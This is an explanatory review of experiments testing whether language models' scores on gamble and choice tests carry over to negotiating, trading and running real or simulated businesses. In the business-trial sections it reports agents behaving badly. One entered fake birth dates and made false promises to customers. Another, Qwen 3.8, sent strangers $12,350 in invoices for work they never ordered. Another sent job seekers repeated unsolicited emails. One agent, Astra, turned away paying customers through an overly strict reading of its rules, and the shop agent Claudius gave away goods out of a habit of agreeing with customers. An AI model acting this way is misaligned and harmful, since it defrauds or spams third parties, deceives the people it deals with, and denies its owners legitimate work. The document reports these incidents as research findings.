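All five models had the same prompt, which advised them to open aggressively and pace their concessions, but they differed in how well they did this. The ruby negotiations in Project Deal fit the same explanation, since Opus's asking price was already 50% higher than Haiku's.

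Opening high is not always enough to earn the most. In the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, o3 also got the best prices but closed fewer deals than average, and GPT-4.1, a conversational model, made the most profit.

### Reasoning and bad deals

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) makes a closer comparison within one model family. A buyer and a seller bargained over the number of units to trade and the total payment, and only the buyer knew whether demand was high or low. When GPT-5.2 sold to the smaller GPT-5-mini, it averaged a profit of $931. When they switched roles, GPT-5-mini made $680 as the seller. GPT-5.2 also captured a larger share of the gains than GPT-5-mini in either role, as Opus did against Haiku.

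Avoiding losses depended more on reasoning. The prompts told both sides to reject any contract that would lose them money. Even so, when GPT-4o-mini bargained with a copy of itself, at least one side lost money in 36% of the deals. The figure was 20% for Qwen2.5-14B, the other model without reasoning training, and below 3% for the seven reasoning models in the main experiment.

Size seems to have had a smaller effect than reasoning training. Within the Qwen3 family, loss-making deals fell from 5.4% at 14 billion parameters to 1.7% at 32 billion and none for the larger Qwen3-Max. The drop from 20% for Qwen2.5-14B to 5.4% for Qwen3-14B was bigger than the drop from the smallest to the largest of these Qwen3 models. However, Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen3-14B also belong to different generations, so reasoning training may not explain the whole difference between them.

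A buyer can avoid a loss-making contract by comparing expected revenue with the payment. Choice tests involve similar calculations, and here the skill seems to carry over to bargaining. But the buyer can't work out how low to bid from this comparison alone.

Liang and Xu also ran GPT-5.2 at three levels of reasoning effort. At higher effort, it reached agreement in fewer rounds, but the split of the gains did not change significantly. Each copy of GPT-5.2 faced another copy at the same setting, so extra reasoning could still give an advantage over an opponent that reasons less. Pitting high effort against low effort would test this.

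Their results on instructions differ from Project Deal's. They told each agent how much value a deal would lose for it with every round of delay, and both sides knew both numbers. In the games between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, changing which agent was more patient moved the buyer's share by about 40 percentage points, compared with 17 for swapping the models' roles. Telling an agent exactly how much it loses by waiting may have more effect than asking it to bargain hard.

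### Exceptions between companies and in richer deals

Liang and Xu found that Qwen3-Max, a leading model, kept only 27% of the gains when it sold to the best models from OpenAI and Google. They argue that a model's maker can therefore matter more than its general ability. But the games included only each company's top model, so they don't show a weak model beating a strong one.

*LLM Rationalis?* (2025) offers a possible counterexample. It reports that GPT-4.1-nano, the smallest model in its family, often captured all the available gains when selling a house, while GPT-4o-mini, another small OpenAI model, did badly even with a stronger bargaining position.

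A good deal also depends on more than price. In the Project Deal market whose trades were honoured, an Opus agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to one he already had, which was probably a bad purchase however well the agent bargained.

When a contract has several terms, both sides can gain by giving way on whatever matters less to them. *From Chats to Markets* (Liu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with terms such as delivery times and the length of a lease. The best of five models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored only 42.3 out of 100 on a measure that rewards finding these joint gains. Average scores were 5.7 points lower in markets with several buyers and sellers than with one of each.

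Opus 4.5, which did well against Haiku, was weak at this kind of bargaining. In *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026), copies of the same model negotiated a job offer with several terms. Two copies of Opus reached 80.0% of the highest possible joint value, compared with 87.4% for pairs of business students and 96.0% for two copies of GPT-5. A harness that tracked the other side's interests and planned each round raised Opus by 10.3 points, to 90.3%, but GPT-5 by only 1 point, to 97.0%.

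## Businesses run with real money

In Project Deal, people told their agents what to sell and which prices to aim for, and the other agents were ready to trade. An agent that starts a business has to decide what to sell, find customers and judge when to stop spending. Three projects in 2025 and 2026 gave models real money and left some or all of these decisions to them. The only business that began to make money was an office shop at Anthropic, and by then the company had changed the model, its tools and its instructions.

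### Fifteen businesses in 77 hours

In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, published in December 2026, three models each devised and started five businesses, with $1,000 for each business. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each business had a US bank account, a debit card, a way to take card payments, web hosting, a browser and email, and that its agent could start other agents to help. The rules banned cold outreach and required easy refunds, delivery within 24 hours, and a product that customers couldn't get simply by asking a chatbot.

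All 15 businesses lost money. The table's last column adds revenue to losses to show how much each business spent on average.

| | Sales | Revenue | Average loss | Range of losses | Average spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 | $18 to $254 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 | $95 to $503 | $342 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 | $130 to $311 | $282 |

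Fable was the only model that sold steadily. Four sales of energy-code reports, which builders need for permits, brought in $316, and two orders for same-day funeral programmes brought in $338. Its other five sales, four of them by a Santa business, came to about $44. The funeral business had the highest revenue of all 15 businesses, but it spent about $840 and so also had the largest loss, which was half of Fable's total. With only five businesses per model, the gap between Fable and Astra could easily be due to chance.

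Every sale in the trial came through Google Ads. According to Faisal, 1.7% of the clicks on Fable's ads led to a purchase, compared with about 4% for a typical business run by people. Eleven sales at that rate imply roughly 650 clicks. Fable spent about $2.64 per click, counting all its costs, and took in about $1.08. If 4% of the same visitors had bought at the same average price, revenue would have been about $1,640, still slightly less than the $1,711 Fable spent.

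In a choice test, Fable would almost certainly have refused to pay $2.64 for a 1.7% chance of a $63 sale. In the trial, it had to estimate that chance from a handful of sales while paying for every visitor. Continuing to pay for a while may have been sensible, since each click also helped show whether the business could work.

The trial doesn't show what size or reasoning training contributes, since it included only one model from each company and tested none at lower effort settings. The results differ from those of the simulated vending business, where Fable 5.2 came only twelfth.

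### How spending little came first

An agent that left its $1,000 untouched would have beaten all three models. Faisal quotes Andon Labs as saying that Astra won by "calculating that doing nothing was the most profitable strategy". Astra did, however, spend an average of $65 per business on advertising. The trial was so short that its results include almost every cost but leave out much of what the spending might bring in later.

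Suppose a business spends $200 in its first three days on a website and on finding out which ads work, then makes $10 a day. It is $200 down when a three-day trial ends, breaks even on day 23 and is about $3,400 up after a year. An agent that does nothing has a profit of zero throughout. Ranking by profit after three days therefore puts the idle agent first, even though the business makes more over the year.

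Astra may still have been right that its businesses would fail, but it had little evidence. 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026) reports Andon Labs' view that Astra based this conclusion more on pessimism than on data, and a rough calculation supports that view. At $2.64 a click, $65 buys about 25 visitors. A business that converted visitors at Fable's rate would have about a 65% chance of selling nothing to 25 visitors, and five such businesses would have about a 12% chance of making no sales at all. Astra's lack of sales is therefore weak evidence that nobody wanted its products.

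Some of the inaction also came from how Astra interpreted its instructions. It would not agree to websites' terms of service for a business, and it asked people for help 21 times. It also applied the 24-hour delivery rule so strictly that it rejected customers who were ready to pay. The score doesn't separate this kind of inaction from a decision that an advertisement isn't worth its price.

Gemini needed less help and completed tasks that the other models passed to a person. But it twice entered made-up birth dates on sign-up forms and promised customers things it didn't yet have. Fable refused to give a false birth date. Gemini made only one sale despite its greater independence.

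### What a longer trial could change

More time would let a business use what it learned from its first ads, build a reputation and perhaps get repeat customers, but it would help only if the agent improved. Fable's businesses lost an average of $203 in 77 hours, and at that rate $1,000 would last about 16 days. The Santa business would also lose most of its market after Christmas.

A longer trial would not necessarily stop an idle agent from winning either, because doing nothing would still be the best strategy if every business kept losing money. Andon Labs' vending simulation discourages inaction by charging a daily fee for the machine. However, this tests how well an agent runs a business it is already committed to, not how well it judges whether to start one.

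Short trials can also make a business look better than it is. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) described the first two weeks of a Stockholm café that Andon Labs leased and handed to an agent named Mona. Some of the early customers probably came out of curiosity, and two weeks is too short to show how many will become regulars.

### Anthropic's office shop

In Anthropic's *Project Vend*, which began in 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month under the name Claudius. The shop consisted of a small refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for payment. Claudius chose what to stock, set prices, dealt with suppliers and answered employees on Slack. People from Andon Labs did the physical work and, without telling Claudius, also played the wholesalers.

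The shop lost money. Its value fell most steeply when Claudius bought a large number of metal cubes and priced them below cost. An employee had jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, which started a fashion for them, and Claudius quoted prices without checking its costs. It also gave away goods and handed out discount codes. When an employee asked why it offered a 25% staff discount when 99% of its customers were staff, it announced a plan to end the codes, but brought them back within days.

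Claudius missed one of its opportunities when a customer offered $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs about $15 online. It replied that it would bear the request in mind. Most models would surely answer correctly if a choice test asked whether to buy something for $15 and sell it for $100. But Claudius received the offer as a chat message, and had to look up the cost and then act.

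Claudius showed a similar gap in its pricing. It raised a price in response to strong demand only once, from $2.50 to $2.95 for a citrus fruit. It also kept charging $3 for Coke Zero after a customer pointed out that the neighboring staff fridge had the same drink for free.

Anthropic thought better tools and instructions could fix many of these failures. It also suspected that training Claude to be a helpful assistant had made it too willing to agree to customers' requests. If so, Claudius gave discounts less because it calculated badly than because it kept a habit that is useful in a chatbot but bad for a shop.

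### A better model with better tools

By December 2025, the shop's weeks with a negative profit margin had largely disappeared, according to *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic's account of the second phase. Claudius had become better at finding goods, pricing them at a profit and completing sales. It had also opened a second machine in San Francisco and others in New York and London.

Anthropic had replaced Sonnet 3.7 with Sonnet 4.0 and later Sonnet 4.5. But it had also given Claudius:

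- an inventory system that always showed what each item had cost;
- a web browser for comparing suppliers and delivery times;
- software for keeping track of customers and orders;
- payment links, so that customers could pay before Claudius ordered their goods;
- revised instructions, including a requirement to check prices and delivery times before making an offer.

Any of these changes could have raised profits without a better model. Sonnet 3.7 might have stopped selling cubes below cost if it had been shown what they cost. Anthropic considers the required checks among the most effective changes, which suggests that much of the improvement came from the harness. Anthropic also kept adjusting the set-up throughout, with no clear boundary between the phases, so comparing results before and after a model upgrade can't isolate the upgrade's effect.

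Employees also grew tired of pressing Claudius for discounts, and that change would have helped even the original shop. Anthropic could have measured how much the new model contributed by running it and the old model with the same tools, in similar offices at the same time. Reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* did use the set-ups from both phases, but many tried to get free goods, and the set-ups differed in more than the model.

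Adding more agents had mixed results. One new agent designed T-shirts, stress balls and other branded goods, many of which made a decent profit. Another acted as Claudius's chief executive and set sales targets. After it arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. The executive turned down over a hundred requests to treat customers leniently but approved about eight times as many. According to Anthropic, the executive ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its weaknesses. Anthropic thinks the business may have become profitable despite the executive.

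Claudius and its executive also nearly agreed to a contract fixing the price of onions for January. They calculated a price of $0.65 a pound for 400 pounds, or $260. Then an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. A choice test about this deal could cover whether the price was good, but the deal's legality was what mattered.

In June 2026, Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson told Fortune (2026) that the office business had done so well after six months that it had become "a bit boring", and he doubted that people could do much better. His company helped build the shop, so his opinion is weaker evidence than accounts or a trial with a human manager would be.

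The office also made Claudius's job easier than starting a business from nothing. Customers worked a short walk from the fridge and told Claudius on Slack what they wanted, so it hardly had to look for them. It still had to choose stock and control its spending.

### An app without customers

In July 2026, Bottleneck Labs, a company that experiments with autonomous agents, put its agent in charge of GutCheck, a live iPhone app, for 24 hours (*We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business*). The agent had to find users itself, and it had $350, a computer and an instruction to grow the business as much as possible.

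The agent soon judged that finding users mattered more than improving the app, but it couldn't reach many. Bot checks kept it off Reddit and Product Hunt, and login problems stopped it from advertising through Apple and Meta. It did persuade the founder of a patients' group to post about the app on the group's forum, and it repeatedly emailed the app's existing testers.

The agent eventually paid $99.50 for a campaign to recruit 50 testers and encouraged them to buy the app. This payment accounts for the entire drop in its cash, from $350 to $250.50. The number of users rose from 61 to 66, with no new revenue. In the last 12 hours, the agent changed the price six times and finally made the app free. That may attract more users before a deadline, but it gives up any income from them. Since the prompt asked for growth and didn't mention profit, the agent could have counted more users as success.

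Bottleneck Labs puts the loss at $447, which is $347.50 more than the cash that left the accounts. The difference is probably computing costs, since the agent processed 320.7 million input tokens and the company counted such costs in its next trial.

Technical problems, not just the model, caused some of the failure. A broken card service kept the agent from paying normally. The web browser also used up the computer's memory, which froze the run for three hours. The agent had full control of the machine but never detected the problem.

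### Seven agents with $300 each

The second trial, Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), gave seven agents, each running on a different model, 72 hours to make as much money as they could. They had no existing product. Their combined cash fell from $2,100 to $1,740.20, and their only revenue was $5 that Grok 4.5 paid itself. The reported loss of nearly $3,200 consists of about $2,800 in computing costs and about $360 in spending.

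The agents' ads appeared only 76 times, and their websites had 11 genuine visitors. Even at the 1.7% conversion rate of Fable's ads, 11 visitors would usually buy nothing, so the lack of sales is weak evidence about whether the products were any good.

The agents relied mainly on email, sending 2,797 messages. Grok offered to rewrite résumés for people who had posted in a public thread for job seekers, and one of them complained of getting about three emails a day. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 sold audits of computer code. After its email providers blocked it, the model sent strangers 50 invoices totalling $12,350 for work they hadn't ordered, because the payment company would email the invoices. Bottleneck Labs stopped the run and cancelled the invoices. Any payment would have counted as a success under a score based only on money.

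Almost every agent told its harness to pause for most of the 72 hours. Some waiting makes sense when an agent has sent offers and needs replies, but Muse, Meta's model, paused for over 40 hours straight, more than half the trial. Pausing also keeps computing costs down, so an idle agent could finish ahead of an active one here too. That probably wasn't why the agents paused, since their prompt asked them to make money and Bottleneck Labs didn't limit their token use.

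GPT-5.6 Sol earned nothing in either trial, although it had made more money than any other model in E-Commerce Bench. In that benchmark, a program supplied customers over a simulated year, while in the trials the model had one to three days and had to find customers itself. In the second trial, it offered to fix companies' web pages within 48 hours, sent 20 messages and got no replies.

The losses in Make Me a Million-Bench exclude computing costs, which Faisal notes Andon Labs didn't publish. The seven agents in Bottleneck Labs' second trial used about $400 of computing each over a similar period. If Andon Labs' agents used as much, their average loss would be about $580 instead of $183. The ranking could also change, because the models differ in price and in how much reasoning they do, and the $114 gap between Astra's and Fable's average losses is much smaller than $400.

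## What the choice tests measure and what managing money adds

Reasoning training has had its clearest effect on tests that state the options, payoffs and odds. A model that manages money has to find out most of these itself and then act on them hundreds or thousands of times. The money-management experiments also seldom separate the effects of model size and reasoning training, so the last column of this table is less informative in the lower rows.

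| Case | What the model is given | What it must find out | Linked decisions | Standard of success | Effect of size, version and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5's budgets | Prices and a budget | Nothing | None | Consistency | Only one model tested |
| STEER | A question and possible answers | Nothing | None | Right answers | Larger models scored higher, and asking for reasoning helped |
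| Preference and belief questions | Payoffs, odds and other facts | Nothing | None | Expected utility, Bayes' rule | Larger and newer models did better on beliefs, worse on preferences |
| Gambles with stated odds | Payoffs and odds | Nothing | None | Expected value | Large gain from reasoning training, little from size |
| Gambles with histories | Lists of past payoffs | The odds | None | Expected value | Reasoning models ahead, but some small ones lost most of their advantage |
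| Vending-Bench 2 | $500, a machine and tools | Suppliers, prices, demand | 3,000 to 6,000 messages | Final balance | Newer versions mostly earned more; size had mixed effects; extra effort didn't help |
| AutoVend | 40,000 yuan, a catalogue, 20 sites | Demand at each site | 180 days of decisions | Net assets, compared with a textbook rule | No clean comparison |
| KellyBench | £100,000, odds and past results | Better probabilities than the bookmaker's | 500 to 1,000 tool calls | Growth of the bankroll | No clean comparison |
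| Project Deal | $100 and the owner's wishes | What other agents will accept | About five deals per person | Number and price of deals | The larger model did better |
| Make Me a Million-Bench | $1,000 per business and tools | A product and its customers | 77 hours of decisions | Profit | No clean comparison |

Project Deal is the main exception, because Anthropic assigned the two models at random. But of the five cases in which agents handled money, its agents had the least to find out.

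### The same models on both kinds of task

No published study seems to have given the same models both a choice test and a long money-management task to see whether their scores rise together, which would be the obvious way to look for transfer. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* leaves open whether the preferences it measured still determine a model's choices when the model reasons at length.

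Two experiments come closer by comparing what models choose when asked with what they do afterwards. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) covers seven models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Kimi K2.5. The experimenters fitted a ranking of outcomes to each model's choices between pairs, and the rankings predicted 94% of further choices on average. These orderly preferences did not reliably motivate the models' behaviour. However, the outcomes concerned religions, animals, countries and policies rather than money.

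*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates models' preferences from their stated choices, then uses them to predict behaviour in the final round of several games involving money, when players have no later rounds to plan for. The predictions were most consistently wrong about the model's own monetary payoff. Stated choices can therefore predict behaviour poorly even when no long-term planning is involved.

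At least two of the 20 models that Ge and colleagues tested in a gamble experiment also have published results on Vending-Bench 2. Epoch AI's profile *Claude Haiku 4.5* gives the model's final balance as $459, less than the $500 it started with. Sherwood News' *Gemini 3 is insanely good at visual reasoning* reports that GPT-5.1 made considerably less than Gemini 3 Pro, which finished with $5,478.

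In *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) had models choose between a sure amount of tokens and an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing. They raised the sure amount one token at a time and scored each model by estimating the point at which it switched from the gamble to the sure amount. A model that gambles when offered a sure 9 tokens but accepts a sure 10 scores about 9.5, which counts as risk-neutral. A lower score means more caution.

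| Model | Result on the choice test | Vending-Bench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Correlation with the expected-value maximiser of at least 0.86 | Well below $5,478 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Correlation below 0.5 | $459 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Switches at 9.10 tokens | $11,182 ± $2,094 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Switches at 9.50 tokens | $9,619 ± $1,338 |
| GLM-5.2 | Switches at 9.50 tokens | $8,314 ± $1,084 |

These models provide little evidence about how choice test results relate to managing money. Two unrelated tests would rank any two models in the same order half the time. GPT-5.1 and Haiku 4.5 also differ in maker and probably in size, not just in reasoning training. Among the last three models, the one furthest from risk neutrality earned the most, but the ranges overlap.

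Andon Labs suspected that GPT-5.1 did relatively badly because it was too trusting. If so, its skill with gambles was irrelevant, because the odds given in a choice test are always accurate.

### When every model gets full marks

Another problem is that choice tests can't rank reasoning models once nearly all of them choose like the expected-value maximiser. More overlapping models would not solve this.

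Mikaelson and colleagues gave the 20-token gamble to fifteen OpenAI models from five generations, in up to three sizes. The full-sized GPT-4.1 switched at 7.57 tokens, GPT-5.1 at 9.29 and GPT-5.6 at 9.49. Larger models also gave steadier answers than smaller ones of the same generation. The smallest version of GPT-5.4 still switched at 7.06, but all three sizes of GPT-5.6 were within half a token of risk neutrality, so the test could no longer separate large models from small ones.

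The models' business results are still far apart. GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.2 both score 9.50 when they choose for themselves, but in E-Commerce Bench, Sol finished with more than four times as much money as GLM did at the better of its two effort settings.

A lack of correlation among the best models is no evidence that choosing well between gambles is unrelated to managing money, because their choice scores barely differ. Similarly, if all of a bank's job applicants got full marks on an arithmetic test, the marks couldn't predict who would become the best trader, even though someone who can't do arithmetic would be a terrible one. Testing weaker models would spread out the choice scores, but many of those models would then bunch together at the bottom of the money-management task, as Haiku 4.5 nearly did.

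Models reached the ceiling on consistency tests even earlier. With the standard wording, GPT-3.5 already scored close to perfect in 2023, so no later model could improve on it by much. Andrews notes that this experiment used only two goods and a limited number of budgets, and suggests that a test with more goods might be harder.

A perfect score on a gamble test may also not be what an owner wants. When Mikaelson and colleagues raised the average value of a gamble from $10 to $10 million, GPT-5.6 Sol went from risk neutrality to accepting a guaranteed payment about 8% below that value. The discount rose from about 5% to 15% for Opus 5, and from 10% to 24% for Claude Sonnet 5. A model that looks risk-neutral on small bets may therefore be cautious with a large fund.

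In another question, a manager of teachers' pensions chose between a fund with a guaranteed return and one with an even chance of returning 12% or 2% a year. In one trial, Opus 5 took a guaranteed 6% although it had calculated that the gamble averaged 7%. It reasoned that a shortfall would hurt the pensioners more than a surplus would help them. This choice would count as a failure if answers were scored by their closeness to those of an expected-value maximiser, but many pension trustees would agree with it.

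More realistic questions like this separate the models again, but by their attitude to risk. Opus 5 was strongly cautious in six of thirteen such scenarios, while most of the other models stayed close to neutral in almost all of them. There is no reason to assume that either attitude makes a model better at running a shop. Mikaelson and colleagues warn that answers about lotteries may not predict what a model does as an agent.

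### Does general capability raise both scores?

If a study found that models with better choice-test scores earn more, the simplest explanation would be that more capable models do better at most tasks. Choosing well between gambles might then contribute nothing to the profit.

Results on different benchmarks are clearly related. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which would make little sense if results on one didn't help predict results on the others. Haiku 4.5 scores 143 on this index and ranks 109th of 240 models, and its Vending-Bench 2 balance is also far from the top. Over time, record balances on Vending-Bench 2 have risen almost in a straight line, while OpenAI's models have moved towards risk neutrality.

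If newer models score higher on both choice tests and managing money, the two scores will correlate even if neither ability affects the other. Comparing old models with new ones therefore can't show whether skill on choice tests transfers to managing money or whether models have improved generally.

A better comparison would use models with the same general score but different choice-test scores. If the models that did better on the choice tests still earned more, general capability couldn't be the whole explanation. No study seems to have made this comparison. Epoch AI's profile shows only that models with equal general scores can differ in other ways. An Alibaba model from September 2025 has the same index as Haiku 4.5 but finished Vending-Bench 2 with $72, compared with Haiku's $459.

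General capability doesn't fully explain how well models manage money either. In *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (2026), eleven models allocated the resources of a simulated company. Qwen3.5-9B scored highest, at $78.8 million. That was 4.9 times the score of the 397-billion-parameter version and more than any closed commercial model scored. Two finance professionals using the same tools scored $152.2 million.

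Qwen3.5-9B survived to the end of the simulation in 80% of its attempts. Across all eleven models, only 16% of attempts lasted that long, and five models never reached the end. Qwen3.5-9B is an exception to the idea that larger models manage money better, but its result may depend on one trait, since a habit of keeping plenty of cash could produce it without much skill at investing.

General progress probably explains much of the rise in both kinds of score across generations. It explains the differences among current models less convincingly, since Anthropic's Fable models earned less than the cheaper Opus 5 on Vending-Bench 2.

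### Finding out the odds

An agent can only find out whether a new supplier is cheaper by asking, and whether a product will sell by stocking it. This takes time and money, so the agent has to decide when to stop looking and settle for the best option it has found.

Researchers study this problem with a row of buttons that give random rewards. Each button has a different average reward, which the player can learn only by pressing it. A player who settles on the first good button will miss any better ones, but a player who keeps testing all of them wastes presses on bad ones.

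A standard solution, the upper confidence bound rule, gives untested buttons the benefit of the doubt. In a common version, each button's score is

average reward so far + √(2 ln t / n)

where t is the total number of presses so far and n is the number of times the player has pressed that button. Suppose that after 20 presses, one button has averaged 0.6 over 12 presses and another 0.3 over two. Their scores are about 1.31 and 2.03, so the rule tries the second button again despite its lower average. With more presses, the bonus shrinks and the averages decide.

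Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, gave such problems to Google's Gemma 2 at three sizes. With ten buttons, 50 presses and reasoning before each press, the version with 2 billion parameters tried only 40% of the buttons, while the versions with 9 and 27 billion tried 65%. Without reasoning, all three tried about 25%. Both size and reasoning helped, but the models mostly stopped exploring after about ten presses.

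When a history contained many repetitions of the same button press, the smallest model repeated it up to 96% of the time, regardless of the reward. The largest model did so only 14% of the time, but it still had the bad habit of favouring the best button it had already tried.

The experimenters also had the largest model calculate the upper confidence bound scores before acting. It identified the right button 87% of the time, but it pressed the button the rule recommended 21% of the time and the best of the buttons it had already tried 58% of the time. The model would have got most of the calculations right on a choice test, even though it usually didn't act on them in the experiment.

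Having the model try every button once at the start improved its results the most, and the largest version then did nearly as well as the standard rule. So the model was bad at collecting information about the options, but it could choose sensibly once it had information about all of them, which a choice test provides.

Reinforcement learning on the button problems also made the two smaller models perform better. After this training, the smallest model tried 12 percentage points more of the buttons, and a bonus for trying new ones raised the share further. The result is encouraging for training models to manage money, but this training differs from reasoning training on mathematics, where the problem usually includes everything needed to solve it. Gemma 2 is also an old family without reasoning training, so current models may explore much better.

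Another experiment suggests that reasoning can help a model act on its beliefs without making those beliefs more precise. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had gpt-oss-20b, a small reasoning model from OpenAI, navigate a maze with a key and a locked door. They used the network's internal activity to estimate where the model believed it was and how much it valued each position. They then measured how much value the model lost by not taking the best move according to those estimates.

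That loss was 0.467 when the model had to move at once and 0.268 when it reasoned first. But the model's estimated beliefs about the maze became vaguer after reasoning. The researchers could read its exact location from its activity 35% of the time before reasoning and 13% afterwards. This doesn't prove that the model had less information, because it may have stopped representing its location so clearly once it had chosen a move.

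If the pattern holds for managing money, reasoning would help most when a model already has good information. It would help the models betting in KellyBench less, because their main problem was bad forecasts.

### Carrying out many steps

A small improvement in how often each decision is right can make a large difference over a long task. If each step succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of completing t steps without an error is p to the power of t.

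| Reliability per step | Chance of no error in 500 steps | Length of task with a 50% chance of no error |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.7% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 61% | 693 steps |

On a choice test with 100 questions, the first agent would miss about one and the second usually none. Their scores would be almost the same, but the second agent can complete tasks ten times as long. A choice test on which agents already score near the maximum could therefore fail to show the improvements that matter for running a business.

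*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a task that needs no planning or judgment. Each model was given a list of words, each with a number between −99 and 99. On every turn, it received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The models came from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, had between 4 and 32 billion parameters, and had to answer without thinking first.

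All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, but they soon began making errors. Even the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 had less than a 50% chance of reaching the fifteenth turn without one. Larger models went much longer without an error than smaller ones. This difference is some of the best evidence that size matters for long tasks, because the models within each family are closely related and the task requires almost no knowledge.

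The models also became less accurate over successive turns, partly because their earlier mistakes remained in the conversation history. To show this, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with a mixture of right and wrong ones. The more wrong answers the history contained, the more mistakes the models made on turn 100. Models with over 200 billion parameters could handle a long history of correct answers but still did worse after a history of errors.

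Reasoning made the biggest difference here. With thinking on, a history of only wrong answers did not lower Qwen3 models' accuracy on turn 100. Thinking also let models do far more in a single turn. Without it, even the very large DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 couldn't reliably add more than six numbers at once. Among reasoning models, Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and GPT-5 managed 2,176, each with at least 80% accuracy.

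Reasoning training could therefore raise a model's gamble score by helping it calculate expected values, and raise its shop's profits by helping it keep accurate accounts for months. The two scores would then be correlated, but the correlation would not show that better choices between gambles cause better management.

Sinha and colleagues say that doing well on their task is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks. Even "necessary" may be too strong for a business, because a spreadsheet can keep the running total. Their finding about past mistakes may not fully carry over either, because an agent's history of emails, errors and half-finished plans is much messier than a list of sums. In KellyBench, Kimi K2.5 kept repeating a broken command despite running at maximum reasoning effort.

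### Repairing mistakes

Most business errors don't ruin a shop, so the 0.7% figure for 500 steps is less alarming than it would be if a single error did. An agent that orders too much lemonade can sell the extra later, and one that sets a bad price can change it the next day. The total cost of an agent's mistakes depends on how often it makes them, how expensive they are and how long their effects last.

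Suppose an agent makes a mistake, such as leaving a machine empty, in 1% of its steps, and each mistake hurts sales until the agent fixes it. If a fix takes five steps on average, the business has a problem about 5% of the time. If it takes 100 steps, the business has a problem half the time. An agent that makes a tenth as many mistakes but also takes 100 steps to fix each one has a problem about 9% of the time. In this example, noticing and fixing problems quickly helps more than avoiding 90% of them.

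The collapses in the original Vending-Bench usually began with a trivial mistake that the models failed to correct. A choice test with separate questions can't measure whether a model recovers from its mistakes, because a mistake on one question doesn't affect the next.

A bettor who stakes 98% of the bankroll on one match and loses can't earn it back by being careful afterwards. So in tasks like KellyBench, avoiding catastrophic errors matters much more than keeping the overall error rate low.

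### When textbook play earns less

The earlier examples assume that a better choice helps if the agent carries it out properly. This assumption can fail when other people or agents are involved.

In a public-goods game, each of four players decides whether to keep some money or put it in a common pot. The pot doubles and the players share it equally. Suppose each has 100 points. A player who contributes all 100 gets only 50 back from that contribution, so keeping the money always pays more in a single round. But if everyone contributes, each player ends up with 200 points instead of the 100 they would have if everyone kept their money.

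Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, gave a single-round version of this game to four pairs of models, with 100 trials each:

| Family | Contributed without reasoning | Contributed with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (GPT-4o and o1) | 96 | 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 100 | 2 |
| DeepSeek (V3 and R1) | 23 | 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 99 | 93 |

In three of the families, the reasoning version usually or almost always made the textbook choice. GPT-4o's contributions fell from 96% to 33% when it worked through 15 steps before deciding, so extra reasoning can have this effect without any change in training. Claude hardly changed when its extended thinking was on, which suggests that other parts of a model's training can outweigh the effect of extra reasoning.

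Li and Shirado then had groups of four models play ten rounds, telling them only that future interactions were uncertain. Groups of only GPT-4o earned an average of 3,932 points, while groups of only o1 earned 740. The more o1 models a group contained, the less it earned.

Within a mixed group, however, o1 earned more than GPT-4o because it benefited from the others' contributions. The reasoning model would therefore have ranked first if players were compared within such a group, but last if whole groups were compared.

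*Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) found a similar pattern in a game where players could join an institution that punished those who didn't contribute. Conventional models almost never free-rode, and they joined the institution more often and earned more than reasoning models did.

Irrationality is too simple an explanation for how the reasoning models played the longer game. Keeping the money is always best in a single round, but when players meet again, contributing can earn a player more if it persuades others to contribute too. The o1 groups may have applied the familiar textbook answer for a single round to a repeated game. The instructions also didn't make the number of rounds clear, so the models had little to plan with.

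Cooperation can also harm people outside the group. When several agents run vending machines in the same place, an agent that refuses to join a cartel resembles a player who won't contribute to the shared pot. The sellers earn less, but customers get cheaper drinks. Whether reasoning models should cooperate more depends on whom they would cooperate with and who would be harmed.

### An experiment that would settle the question

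A decisive test of transfer would train several copies of one base model in different ways, keeping everything else as similar as possible. One copy would become a conversational model. A second would get reasoning training on mathematics and programming. A third would get the conversational training plus a short course on choosing between gambles, to raise its choice-test score without the broader benefits of reasoning training.

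The third copy makes it possible to tell the explanations apart. If that copy earned more than the plain conversational model, better choices between gambles would have transferred to managing money. If only the reasoning copy earned more, the cause would probably be something else that reasoning improves, such as keeping track of many steps. If neither copy earned more, the gains on choice tests would not have transferred, at least for that model and that business.

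Open models such as Olmo 3 offer a starting point, but Olmo 3's existing versions don't allow quite a clean comparison, because the conversational version was built from the reasoning one. Both versions should instead be trained from the same base model on similar amounts of text. Repeating the experiment with a larger base model would show whether size changes the result.

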